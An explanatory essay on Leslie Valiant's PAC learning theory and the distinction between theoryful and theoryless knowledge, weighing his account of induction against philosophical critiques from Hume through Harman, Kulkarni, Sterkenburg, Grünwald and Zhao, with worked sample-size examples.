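# Leslie Valiant on induction: learnable regularity and knowledge with or without a theory

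## Knowledge with a theory and knowledge without one

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard University, won the 2010 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In 1984 he proposed a mathematical definition of learning from examples, later known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Leslie Valiant FRS*, this definition became a theoretical basis for machine learning.

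In *Probably Approximately Correct*, a book for general readers, Valiant (2013) asks how living things cope with a world they have no theory of. Worms burrow without knowing any physics. Most people manage their money adequately in an economy they don't fully understand, and handle complicated social situations without being able to say how. Valiant wants to know why such behaviour works and, more puzzling to him, how anything becomes capable of it. His answer is that living things learn it from experience, which can succeed wherever the world contains lasting patterns simple enough for the learner to find.

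Learning from examples is a form of induction, which means inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume did not deny that people reason this way, but he asked what justifies it, a question known as the problem of induction. However many times the sun has risen, it does not follow that it will rise tomorrow. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two kinds of argument that Hume considered as possible justifications. A logical proof fails because the sun could fail to rise without contradiction. An argument from experience, that induction will go on working because it has worked so far, is itself an inference from past to future, so it assumes what it is meant to justify.

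Valiant uses the same phrase in a slightly different sense. A child who has seen a few apples or chairs can recognise the next one, and children who have seen different examples largely agree. He treats this as a reproducible natural phenomenon, like an apple falling from a tree, and looks for a scientific explanation. That explanation need not be the kind of justification Hume sought.

Valiant's explanation relies on learning algorithms. An algorithm is a procedure specified fully enough for a computer to carry out. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers (6, for 30 and 42) is one, and Euclid built into it everything it needs. A learning algorithm starts with much less. It produces a rule from examples and is judged by how well that rule works on new cases. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who reviewed the book for SIAM News (2013),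 gives the example of a learner given a sample of animals, each labelled "a mammal" or "not a mammal". If the sample includes no platypus or echidna, the learner may produce the rule that mammals have hair, are warm-blooded, suckle their young and bear them live. The rule is wrong about platypuses and echidnas, which lay eggs, but right about every other animal.

### Theoryful and theoryless

The book opens with the mathematician John von Neumann telling a meeting of computing specialists in 1947 that mathematics was only a small and very simple part of life. When they laughed, he replied that people doubt this only because "they do not realize how complicated life is". Valiant agrees. The essential content of general relativity fits in a one-line equation, which yields accurate predictions about situations nobody had thought of when Einstein wrote it down. No comparable equation exists for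 a job interview, an investment or the choice of a life partner. Nobody can identify all the facts that might matter, and even a person who had them all might have no reliable way to use them to make the best decision.

Valiant calls knowledge theoryful where there is a good predictive theory, usually a mathematical or scientific one, and theoryless where there is not. An astronomer who predicts a planet's orbit from Newton's laws is theoryful, and so is a chemist who uses the principles of chemistry to predict what happens when two chemicals mix. Valiant considers a card player who calculates the odds on an opponent's hand "equally theoryful", even though the calculation gives only odds. He requires the prediction to come from a principled calculation, so a player who goes by feel is not theoryful, even though the same mathematics applies to both players.

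That condition matters because the distinction is relative to the decision maker. Gravity and mechanics may be theoryful to a physicist but not to a bird or a fish, which has to deal with the same physical world and presumably does so without following any theory. Valiant often leaves out the decision maker and calls a subject theoryless because nobody has a theory of it. This is harmless as long as one remembers that the subject can become theoryful when somebody finds a theory.

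Valiant is vaguer about how good a theory has to be. In an interview unrelated to Valiant, the computer scientist Yann LeCun points out that people could predict the paths of the planets quite well centuries ago, but needed complicated rules for why some planets appear at times to move backwards (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*). The backward motion is easy to explain once one knows that the Earth also circles the Sun and is overtaking those planets. The old rules were a good theory if accurate prediction is enough, but not if a good theory must also describe what is really going on. Valiant's own examples are clear, but a wide range of cases falls between them.

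### Coping as a kind of learning

Valiant calls the algorithms behind theoryless coping "ecorithms", joining "algorithm" to the Greek root of "ecology". An ecorithm becomes effective by learning from its environment, which is often far more complicated than the ecorithm itself. It may run on a computer, in an animal's brain, or over many generations of a species, in which case evolution is the learning process.

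Valiant claims that all the coping mechanisms in nature come from learning in this wide sense. He argues that if life has a mechanistic explanation, then every coping behaviour came from some mechanism interacting with an environment. That mechanism is a computation by the Church–Turing hypothesis, the principle that a single notion of computation captures every mechanical process. He defines ecorithms broadly enough to include any computation that interacts with an environment, so he concludes that ecorithms account for all coping behaviour.

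The claim follows almost entirely from the definition. It is so broad that it can hardly be false, and for the same reason it does not identify which algorithm a bird is running. Valiant acknowledged in Quanta Magazine's *Searching for the Algorithms Underlying Life* (2016) that biologists and computer scientists had yet to identify the specific ecorithms that biology uses. Davis, in SIAM News, questioned whether it is reasonable to view adaptation as the execution of an algorithm at all, particularly in the first stages of life, when self-replicating chemicals were forming.

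Valiant tells the reader to be cautious about the argument and uses machine learning as a "sanity check". Machine learning finds patterns in data that are useful for prediction and need not explain anything. Amazon and Netflix recommend books and films this way. The recommendations are useful even though there is no theory of what a given customer will like, and the customer's tastes may change completely tomorrow.

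His best example is credit card fraud. Financial institutions use learning algorithms to decide whether an attempted purchase is likely to be fraudulent, based on information such as where the cardholder has shopped before and data from many past transactions. The algorithms give the institutions a statistical edge. Their developers may have worked from excellent mathematics, so the development of the algorithms may well be theoryful. Fraud itself remains theoryless, because criminals keep inventing new schemes and nobody has laws of fraud from which to derive them.

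Machine learning has since provided another example of knowledge without a theory. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll (Carroll, in *Leslie Valiant on Learning and Educability in Computers and People*), Valiant said that people who produce flowing sentences don't know exactly how they do it. They learn the skill from many examples, as ChatGPT does.

This shows that a mechanical procedure can make valuable predictions about a subject of which nobody has a theory, which supports Valiant because one might have doubted it. It is much weaker evidence that birds and people cope in the same way, since two mechanisms can produce the same skill in different ways.

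### Whether anything learns without a theory

Philosophers of science have been arguing over a closely related claim. Their subject is machine learning in science generally, not Valiant's work in particular, so their arguments apply to his view only to the extent that they use "theory" in his sense.

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, the philosopher Mel Andrews (2025) attacks the "theory-free ideal", the belief that with enough data machine learning can find the truth about a subject without any prior ideas about it. Andrews starts from Hume's point that observations alone do not justify any generalisation. Even counting several experiences as instances of the same phenomenon requires a concept of that phenomenon. Machine learning is a formal method of induction, so it needs prior ideas too, and Andrews finds people supplying them when they frame the problem, collect the data, design and train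 the model, and judge the results. In Davis's mammal example, somebody had to decide that hair and body temperature were worth recording.

Andrews also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems. If one gives equal weight to every possible environment, no learning algorithm generalises better than any other. Algorithms that do well in our world do so because their built-in preferences happen to suit it.

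The harm that Andrews has in mind appears in single-cell transcriptomics, the study of which genes are active in individual cells. A dataset may cover thousands of genes in millions of cells. Researchers first compress it to some tens of dimensions, then use one of two techniques, t-SNE or UMAP, to flatten it into a coloured two-dimensional plot, where they read clusters of points as groups of similar cells. Advocates recommend the procedure as driven by data and free of human bias. In 2021 the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it on data whose shape they already knew. The resulting plot contained false groupings, and nobody could have recovered the original shape from it. The procedure had relied on assumptions about similarity that its users hadn't examined. Chari and Pachter recommended that researchers say in advance which features they are investigating and what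 they will count as similarity between cells.

This is a good case against the slogan that data speak for themselves, but a weaker one against Valiant, whose theory is mainly about learning from labelled examples. A bank has such examples because it usually finds out which purchases were fraudulent. In normal use, nobody knows what a transcriptomics plot ought to show, which is why the distortions could go unnoticed. Davis complains in SIAM News that Valiant even denies that learning from unlabelled examples is a useful concept for studying nature.

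In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue that people can build machine learning models without reference to "domain-theory", meaning the laws, models, background assumptions and vocabulary of the scientific field in question, but not the mathematics of learning. They contrast such models with the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed. Its equations come from what epidemiologists and immunologists already know, and the data are used only to estimate two rates. By contrast, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers is the same whether the data concern cancer risk or income. They imagine an engineer who trains a network to spot signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, then retrains it to detect arthritis in knee scans without learning anything about knees.

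AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, looks like a counterexample, and Andrews presents it as a triumph of theory-rich machine learning. Termine and colleagues agree that its designers used a lot of biology, but reply that designers of such models don't have to use theory. They also accuse Andrews of shifting between the claim that machine learning necessarily involves theory and the claim that it should.

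Termine and colleagues have a point about that shift, but their own position depends on what they count as "building" a model. They accept that scientists need domain knowledge to use a model, and that some of it gets into the model through the data, which they call "theory-infection". They treat preparing the data as a separate, earlier job because other people usually do it, but this separation is partly just a way of classifying the work. Someone who knows about Alzheimer's had to label the scans that show it, and without those labels the engineer has nothing to train on. Termine and colleagues also measure success by accuracy on new cases of the same kind as the training data, and leave open whether theory would help with other kinds of cases.

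For Andrews, "theory" covers any domain knowledge or conceptualisation of the subject, so the fraud detector already relies on theory because someone decided to record where purchases take place. Termine and colleagues could accept that the data contain some of the bank's knowledge and still say that the training made no use of it. Valiant calls something a theory only if it is a good guide to prediction in its own right, as Newton's laws are. The hunch that location might matter doesn't qualify, because it doesn't identify any fraudulent purchases by itself. Valiant can therefore accept almost everything Andrews says about induction and keep his distinction. He does accept a good part of it. He told Carroll that whoever chooses the learning algorithm also chooses the class of rules it can produce, such as decision trees or neural networks, which is the sort of prior restriction Andrews means.

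Some of Valiant's readers state his claim more strongly than his argument requires. The chemist Joshua Schrier, who discusses Valiant directly (Schrier, in *Probably Approximately Correct by Leslie Valiant*), writes that inductive learning can occur "in the absence of any theory". This is right in Valiant's sense of "theory" but wrong in Andrews's.

The narrow definition doesn't fully answer the objection. A bank's staff choose its data and algorithm, but nobody does this for a bird, so the source of its built-in preferences still needs explaining. Valiant would presumably say they come from evolution, since he told Quanta Magazine that all of an individual's knowledge must come from either learning or the evolutionary process. But he regards evolution as a kind of learning too, so at some point a learner must have started with preferences that it had not learned and that suited the world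 it was in. Andrews paraphrases the no free lunch theorems, with "some artistic license", as the idea that induction would be impossible in a world without learnable regularity. Valiant relies on the same condition. His learners can succeed in any environment that has "certain weak regularities hidden among all the complexities", but no learner can guarantee that it lives in one.

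## The two assumptions that make induction possible, and what they guarantee

In the fifth chapter of his book, Valiant makes that condition precise, starting with an urn that holds millions of marbles. Somebody draws 100 of them at random, and Valiant asks what she can say about the rest.

Someone who has drawn a hundred marbles from an urn can't conclude anything about the rest without making assumptions, since they could be anything. Knowing that the urn's contents will stay the same doesn't help much. Every marble might be different from every other, and then she couldn't infer anything about the rest from her sample.

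Now suppose she knows that there are at most five types of marble. Take any type that makes up more than 5% of the urn. She misses it on a single draw with probability below 0.95, and on all 100 draws with probability below 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.6%. There are at most five such types, so the chance that she has missed any of them is below 3%. At most four types can each make up 5% of the urn or less, because five of them would fill no more than a quarter of it, so together these rarer types account for at most 20%. With about 97% confidence, the types in her sample cover at least 80% of the urn.

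There is a 3% chance that her sample was misleading, in which case her conclusion may be false. Even if the sample was good, up to 20% of the marbles may belong to types she has never seen. She can reduce both numbers by drawing more marbles. Valiant used an earlier version of the urn example in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), the paper that founded the field. There he required 99% confidence that the types drawn make up at least 99% of the marbles. His formula shows that 200 × (S + 4.6) draws are enough if there are S types. That is about 1,920 draws for five types and 10,920 for fifty, regardless of how many marbles the urn contains or the proportions of the types.

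### What the assumptions say about the world

The argument relies on the urn staying the same between the sample and the prediction. The general form of this condition is the invariance assumption, that a learner uses a rule in a situation not fundamentally different from the one in which it learned the rule. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Valiant accepts that learning can fail in this way. He writes that induction is "not logically fail-safe", and that nobody should expect good generalisation if the world suddenly changes.

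Invariance allows individual events to vary. No two days of credit card purchases are alike, but how often each kind of purchase occurs and which kinds are fraudulent must stay the same.

The limit of five types is the urn's version of the learnable regularity assumption, that the world contains a pattern the learner can find with limited data and computation. If a fresh coin toss decided whether each purchase was fraudulent, no amount of data would help predict fraud. Some patterns also require more data than the learner has. An urn with a million types is more orderly than one in which all the marbles differ, but 100 draws would still reveal very little about it. Whether a regularity is learnable therefore depends on the learner's data and computation as well as on the world.

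Multiplying 0.95 by itself a hundred times is also correct only if the draws are independent, so that one marble gives no hint about which comes next. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) includes this in the first of his two assumptions, which is that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and future cases come from the same distribution. What a bird meets in one field on one afternoon is not an independent sample of everything it will meet in its life, so the theory's exact numbers fit a bird less well than they fit an urn.

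### Probably approximately correct

The definition of PAC learning generalises the urn. An unknown rule labels each possible case, such as an animal or a purchase, "yes" or "no". The different cases turn up with unknown probabilities, called the distribution. The learner receives labelled examples drawn from this distribution and must produce its own rule, called a hypothesis. The error of the hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new case drawn from the same distribution.

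A learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its hypothesis has an error of at most ε. The error bound ε corresponds to the 20% of the urn that the sample may not cover, and the failure probability δ to the 3% chance of a misleading sample. The learner must succeed for every ε and δ above zero, every distribution, and every true rule in some class fixed in advance.

The learner must also succeed with a feasible number of examples and computing steps. Both may grow only polynomially with the number of features, for example as its square or cube, and not exponentially. Valiant's reason is biological as well as technical, because an organism has to finish computing within its lifetime.

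Neither ε nor δ can be zero, because some cases are so rare that a learner may never see one, and a random sample can always be unrepresentative. Mistakes on rare cases add little to a rule's error. A rule that misclassifies platypuses has a tiny error for most people who want to recognise mammals, but a large one for somebody who keeps platypuses.

Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that this standard definition differs from the one Valiant published in 1984. His original learner sees only positive examples, can ask whether a case of its own choosing is positive, and must never label a negative case as positive. Suppose a learner knows that the right answer is "yes" either for every case or for every case but one. Under the modern definition this is easy, because the learner can say "yes" to everything unless it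 comes across the exception, which it soon will if the exception is common enough to matter. The 1984 learner never receives the exception as an example and must never label it "yes", so it has to search for the exception by asking about one case after another, which takes far too long when cases have many features.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that the 1984 definition requires strictly more information. Valiant had already mentioned in 1984 that one could allow errors in both directions. Learnability therefore also depends on what a learner sees and which errors it may make.

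### When to trust a rule that fits

Valiant's book has a section called "Occam: When to Trust a Hypothesis", after Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. Suppose a learner chooses from a hypothesis class H containing a finite number of rules, written |H|, and finds one that fits all m examples it has seen. Aaronson sets out a short proof that gives the learner some reason to think the rule will also work on new cases.

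Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is the same step as 0.95¹⁰⁰ in the urn. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, just as the urn argument multiplied 0.6% by five. The learner wants this to be at most δ. Taking natural logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − ε) is at least ε, one finds that it is enough to have

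m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The proof shows that a rule from a small class is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, not that simple rules are more likely to be true. But a class in which every rule has a short description must be small, because ln|H| is proportional to the number of binary digits needed to pick out one rule from the class. Aaronson thinks this comes surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, at least for people who take "simple" to mean "short". The learner has to fix the class before looking at the data, because afterwards anybody can pick a small class that happens to contain a rule that fits.

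The bound would hold even if coin tosses decided the labels. Given enough examples, the learner would then almost certainly find that no rule in a small class fitted them. The regularity assumption is that the true rule belongs to the class, which guarantees that at least one rule in the class fits the examples.

Consider a learner whose cases have ten yes/no features, and who wants an error of at most 10% (ε = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). Suppose the true rule is an "and" rule, such as "an animal is a mammal if it has hair and is warm-blooded and suckles its young". For each feature, an "and" rule can require it to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. Since ln(59,049) is about 10.99 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00, the bound is 140 examples.

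Finding the rule is also easy. Servedio describes a method that starts with all twenty conditions (hair, no hair, warm-blooded, not warm-blooded and so on) and crosses out any that a positive example violates. A single platypus in the sample removes "bears live young". The method never crosses out a condition that belongs to the true rule, so the rule it finds can only err by being too strict.

Now suppose the learner considers every possible rule. Ten yes/no features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinct cases, and a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. The bound is now about 7,130 examples, nearly seven times the number of distinct cases.

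The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer might be enough, so that figure doesn't by itself prove that learning is impossible. If all the cases were equally common, about 2,360 random draws would be expected to show the learner nine tenths of them, but the learner would only be memorising those cases. For any case the learner hasn't seen, and any rule that fits the data and labels that case "yes", there is another rule that labels it "no" and agrees everywhere else. The learner has no reason in the data to prefer either rule. As with the urn in which every marble is different, the learner can't generalise unless the possible rules are restricted.

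The gap widens quickly as the number of features grows. With twenty features instead of ten, "and" rules need 250 examples, while the bound for unrestricted rules rises to about 7.3 million.

A restricted class doesn't have to be finite. "The temperature is between a and b" covers infinitely many rules, one for each choice of a and b, but none of them includes 10 and 20 degrees while excluding 15. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For these temperature rules, it is two. A version of the bound holds with the VC dimension in place of ln|H|. If the VC dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

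### Patterns that are there but out of reach

All this concerns how much data a learner needs. The learner also has to find a rule that fits the data, and for many classes of rules, nobody knows a method much better than trying an enormous number of them.

Valiant gives the example of a neighbour who listens in on a home computer's encrypted wireless connection. The key and the encryption method completely determine the messages. Yet if the encryption works, the neighbour learns nothing from them, even with a powerful computer and a long time to listen. The information is there "in principle, but not in practice".

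The finite-class bound shows that the difficulty has little to do with a shortage of data. Suppose the neighbour obtains the unencrypted versions of some of the messages and wants to predict one binary digit of the next. If the key has 128 binary digits, there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, and 918 examples are enough with the same ε and δ as before. With 95% confidence, any key that fits all the examples will predict well. But a computer that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to test them all.

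Valiant made this argument as early as 1984. If a code is secure even against someone who can have messages of their choice encrypted, then anyone with the key can easily compute the encryption function, but nobody without the key can feasibly learn it. Michael Kearns and Valiant later extended the idea to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore produce as many examples as she likes of encrypted messages with their correct decryptions. If she could learn the decryption rule from these examples, she could read everyone's messages. As Servedio explains, this makes even some fairly simple classes of rules hard to learn, provided that the encryption is secure.

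Nobody has proved that this proviso holds, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable at present. Checking whether a given rule fits the examples is easy. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, then finding a rule that fits would be easy too, for any reasonable class, and nobody has ruled this out. Assumptions about hardness sometimes turn out to be false. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived several limits on learning from a new hardness assumption, and Allen and colleagues soon refuted it by finding an efficient algorithm for the supposedly hard problem.

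The difficulty can also depend on how the learner has to express its answer. For example, a purchase might be fraudulent if it has features A and B, or C and D, or E and F. Servedio shows that if a learner could efficiently find rules of exactly this three-part form, it could also solve a colouring problem that most computer scientists believe to be hard. But the same rule can be written as a longer list of conditions that must all hold: the purchase has A or C or E, it has A or C or F, and so on for all eight combinations. A learner that may answer in this second form can learn the rule efficiently by using the crossing-out method and treating each combination as a single condition. It then predicts well but may never find the short description, which is close to what Valiant means by coping without a theory.

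Valiant applies the same distinctions to the financial crisis of 2008, after which Queen Elizabeth II asked a group of academics why nobody had predicted it. The world may have been changing so randomly that the past held no reliable information about what was coming. The information may have been there, but too complicated for anyone to feasibly extract. Or the crisis may have been predictable, and the forecasters used the wrong algorithm or the wrong data. Valiant doesn't say which explanation is right, but he does say that if somebody could show that reliable predictions about a country's economy are impossible, the only reason to listen to pundits would be entertainment.

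## Whether this answers the problem of induction

PAC learning guarantees that a learner will probably do well if the situation stays the same and contains a pattern that the learner can find. Anyone who takes Hume seriously will ask what reason there is to believe that these conditions hold.

Valiant doesn't try to answer the problem of induction. He writes that as a scientist he has "some advantages over philosophers", because he only has to explain how children generalise from examples and can ignore the many other things called induction. He even sets aside Kepler's discovery of the laws of planetary motion. It may have something in common with a child learning the word "chair", but he suspects it is a by-product of a more basic ability.

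Valiant follows the example of Alan Turing, who in 1936 defined computation mathematically without trying to cover everything that people then meant by "computing". Valiant imagines an informal definition that Turing might have given: a task is mechanically computable if a person of average intelligence can do it while eating spaghetti. Few people could have disputed this, but Valiant doubts that it would have led to the modern computer. He wants an equally precise definition of learning to the one Turing gave for computation, and proposes PAC learning.

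### Explaining success and justifying belief

Suppose a bank's fraud detector worked well all last year, perhaps because fraud followed certain patterns, the algorithm could find them, and the patterns lasted until December. This could fully explain the detector's success without giving the bank any reason to expect the patterns to last another year. A justification of induction would have to supply such a reason.

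An explanation can rely on induction without being circular. A physicist who explains why apples fall relies on past experiments, and Valiant may likewise rely on what biologists and computer scientists have observed so far. He would be arguing in a circle only if he offered his explanation as a reason to trust induction.

Valiant's theorems explain past successes and also apply to future cases. They are deductive, so anybody who accepts the assumptions must accept that the learner will probably do well. This doesn't conflict with Hume's point that the sun could fail to rise without contradiction. If it did fail to rise, the learner's sample was misleading, or this was one of the rare cases where a good rule errs, or one of the assumptions was false, all of which are logically possible.

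### Induction as reliability

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson thinks that anyone interested in induction should pay attention to such a conditional result. He asks why seeing 500 black ravens should give us grounds to expect the 501st to be black. A modern answer would probably appeal to Occam's razor, but we would then have to say what "simpler" means, what the world must be like for the razor to work, and how much data it requires. Aaronson credits PAC learning with large advances on all these questions.

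The theory also implies that the sceptic is sometimes right. A learner who considers every rule in a class with infinite VC dimension can be in the position Hume described, with no grounds for predicting the colour of the next raven.

Aaronson doesn't claim that any of this "dissolves" Hume's problem. He thinks the most serious drawback is the assumption that the learner's new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. That assumption fits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena different in kind from anything yet observed. Aaronson considers finding a good mathematical model of that kind of learning an open problem. Valiant could reply that he had set scientific discovery aside from the start.

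Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni of Princeton University had already connected this mathematics to Hume in their book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). Harman introduced philosophers to PAC learning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002). He and Kulkarni summarise the book in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009), which also contains replies from four critics. Harman and Kulkarni reject the idea that people justify their methods of inference by adjusting them and their beliefs to each other until everything fits, because the results are fragile and unreliable. They propose asking instead how likely a method is to reach correct conclusions. Mathematicians can answer this by proof for some methods.

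Their main example is the method of choosing, from a fixed class, the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data. If the class has finite VC dimension and there is enough data, the chosen rule will almost certainly do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in the class. This holds whatever the distribution, and even if the true rule isn't in the class.

The theorem holds without the learnable regularity assumption, but anyone who wants to use it still has to make that assumption. If fraud were random, a rule nearly as good as the best available one would be useless, because the best one would be useless too.

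The philosopher Paul Thagard objected in Abstracta that people want more from induction than reliability. He could spend an afternoon collecting evidence that everything in his study weighs less than 100 kilograms, and his conclusion would be reliable but pointless. Scientists took much greater risks when they inferred that electrons and viruses exist, and similar inferences sometimes led to things that don't exist, such as phlogiston. Thagard thinks the risks were worth taking because people also want to understand why things happen.

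Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's “Reliable Reasoning”*, makes a similar complaint about the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts, for example, how a new strain of bacterium will fare from how the most similar known strains have fared. He accepts the method as a quick heuristic, but argues that a science that relied on it alone would have no laws or causal models, only "an enormous and ever-growing data bank". This counts against learning theory as an account of science, but hardly against Valiant's project, which is to explain how creatures cope without science.

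Strevens also imagines a traveller about to board an aircraft who wants to hear that there is good reason to believe the theory of aerodynamics behind its design. A learning theorist can only say that the theory came from a method that will eventually lead to the truth.

As a criticism of PAC learning this is partly unfair, because PAC guarantees apply after a definite number of examples and not just eventually. Somebody who draws 100 marbles from Valiant's urn has her 97% confidence as soon as she has drawn them. But Strevens is right that the guarantee applies to the method and not to the belief. The 97% means that at least 97% of the samples she might have drawn would have led her to a true conclusion. To calculate the probability that her conclusion is true given the marbles she did draw, she would have to say how probable she considered each possible urn before she started.

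Harman and Kulkarni conceded much in their reply. They blamed "a serious error in our exposition" for the impression that they were offering a complete theory of inductive reasoning, and said that statistical learning theory was only an interesting part of one. They also answered that a learning method does provide one kind of evidential support, since the data and the features of a new case together support a particular classification of it.

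### New diseases

In *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's “Reliable Reasoning”* (2009), the statistician Glenn Shafer questions an assumption behind the mathematics, that all observations come from the same distribution. He calls it "a very special assumption" and traces the doubt back to 1703. Jacob Bernoulli had written to Leibniz that if a young person outlived an old one in 1,000 observed pairs, and the old one outlived the young one in 500, one could safely consider it twice as probable in future that the young person would outlive the old one. Leibniz replied that new diseases attack mankind, and that no number of observed deaths limits what nature may do next.

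According to Shafer, tests generally show that the order of the examples matters in the data sets researchers use to compare learning methods. Researchers therefore shuffle the examples before they start. Shuffling makes it much more reasonable to assume that order doesn't matter in the experiment, but a bank that uses this year's purchases to make predictions about next year's can't shuffle the two together.

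Shafer argues that the methods work so well in practice because many of them need less stability than the theorems assume. The mix of cases may change as long as the relation between a case's features and its label stays roughly the same. For example, a bank's fraud detector can keep working when purchases from abroad suddenly rise sharply, if the same signs still point to fraud. Harman and Kulkarni replied that the basic theory works well enough when conditions change slowly, and that it has real applications, such as reading handwritten postal codes.

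### From a circle to a regress

Suppose the bank defends its detector by pointing out that fraud has always changed slowly. This helps only if fraud will keep changing slowly, which is another inference from the past to the future. The bank could support that inference with evidence about how criminals behave, but it would then need a reason to think they will keep behaving that way.

Induction's good record can't justify induction, because the appeal to that record is itself inductive. Aaronson recalls a joke about the Anti-Inductivists, who believe that the future won't resemble the past. When asked why they keep a belief that has brought them nothing but misery, they answer that it has never worked before, which is an excellent argument by their own standards.

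The no-free-lunch theorems that Andrews cites seem to make the Anti-Inductivists' predictions no worse than anyone else's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorems with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Every prediction method gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. Expecting more of the same is therefore right no more often, on average over the eight histories, than expecting a change.

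David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Practitioners commonly test several learning methods on data kept out of training and then use the one that does best. Wolpert's conclusion implies that using the one that does worst has just as much formal justification.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion. Giving the eight histories equal weight amounts to assuming that a coin toss decides the taste of the oatmeal every morning. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so all methods do equally well there. Wolpert's critics had replied that the real world is more regular, a claim they then had to prove. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should instead have asked Wolpert to justify the equal weights.

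A weaker result holds without any averaging. For every method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare this to Hume's argument that logic alone cannot show that induction will succeed. Full scepticism also requires accepting that every induction relies on a general assumption that the world is suited to induction, which nobody could support without circularity.

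The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts that every induction requires some assumption, but he denies that there is one assumption that every induction requires. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as everybody having a mother doesn't imply that one person is everybody's mother. A bank needs an assumption about fraud and a bird needs one about berries, but neither depends on nature being uniform in general.

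Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply this idea to machine learning. Many standard algorithms take both the data and a class of rules that the user has chosen. Once the user has fixed a suitable class, theorists can prove that picking the rule with the fewest errors on the data is better than picking the one with the most. This justification is relative to the class and doesn't require any belief about the universe as a whole. Valiant's definition has the same form, because it also fixes the class in advance.

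Sober himself points out that local assumptions need support too, so an endless regress replaces Hume's circle. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less worrying, because induction no longer rests on one enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter, but they think the local view is much closer to how people justify inferences in research.

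Okasha is right that the difference matters in practice. A bank can check whether this month's fraud resembles last month's, but nobody knows how to check whether nature is uniform. Hume's problem remains, however, because the bank can only check months that are already over and must still assume that future months will resemble them.

The local view also suits Valiant's assumption about the class of rules better than his invariance assumption. The class of rules is a local choice, which a user can defend or change from one problem to the next. The invariance assumption is always that future cases will be like past ones. This is Hume's principle of the uniformity of nature, restricted to a particular subject such as fraud or berries.

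Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, looks for the regress in the other assumption, that the class of rules has finite VC dimension. The theorem that Harman and Kulkarni rely on applies only if this is true, and Zhao asks how anyone can tell whether it is. Counting a class's adjustable numbers doesn't settle the question, since the family of sine curves has only two and yet has infinite VC dimension. Zhao proves that no general procedure can decide the question for every class definable using addition and multiplication of whole numbers, even if the procedure may change its answer several times before settling on one.

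Zhao concludes that the problem of induction "resurfaces at a deeper level". The proof rules out a universal test for whether a class has finite VC dimension, but this is less serious for a learner with one particular problem, who doesn't need such a test. Zhao accepts that one can usually settle the question for a given class, and the learner can choose a class for which mathematicians have already settled it.

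*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) states the objection more harshly. It says that PAC learning involves "epistemic circularity" because it assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that this assumption makes it "a mere computation rather than genuine learning", so a PAC learner that gets things right is at best lucky.

This goes too far, because a proof that starts from an assumption is circular only if somebody uses the conclusion to support the assumption. And if genuine learning required a guarantee that the learner's assumptions about the world were true, no child would ever have learned a word. The assessment in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) is more reasonable: the practical success of machine learning hasn't eliminated the problem of induction, but it has shown that inductive procedures can produce models with substantial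 predictive power.

### Learning without a fixed distribution

Some guarantees don't need a fixed distribution. Shafer describes one that he developed with Vladimir Vovk and Akimichi Takemura. A forecaster gives a probability of rain every day and finds out afterwards whether it rained. The three proved that the forecaster can choose probabilities that pass statistical tests of how well they agree with the weather, however the weather turns out. But forecasts can pass such tests without being very useful. If rain were as random as a fair coin toss, a forecaster who said 50% every day would pass.

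Other guarantees limit the number of errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. If that date is still to come, every green emerald examined so far is also grue. The puzzle is why we should expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green rather than blue.

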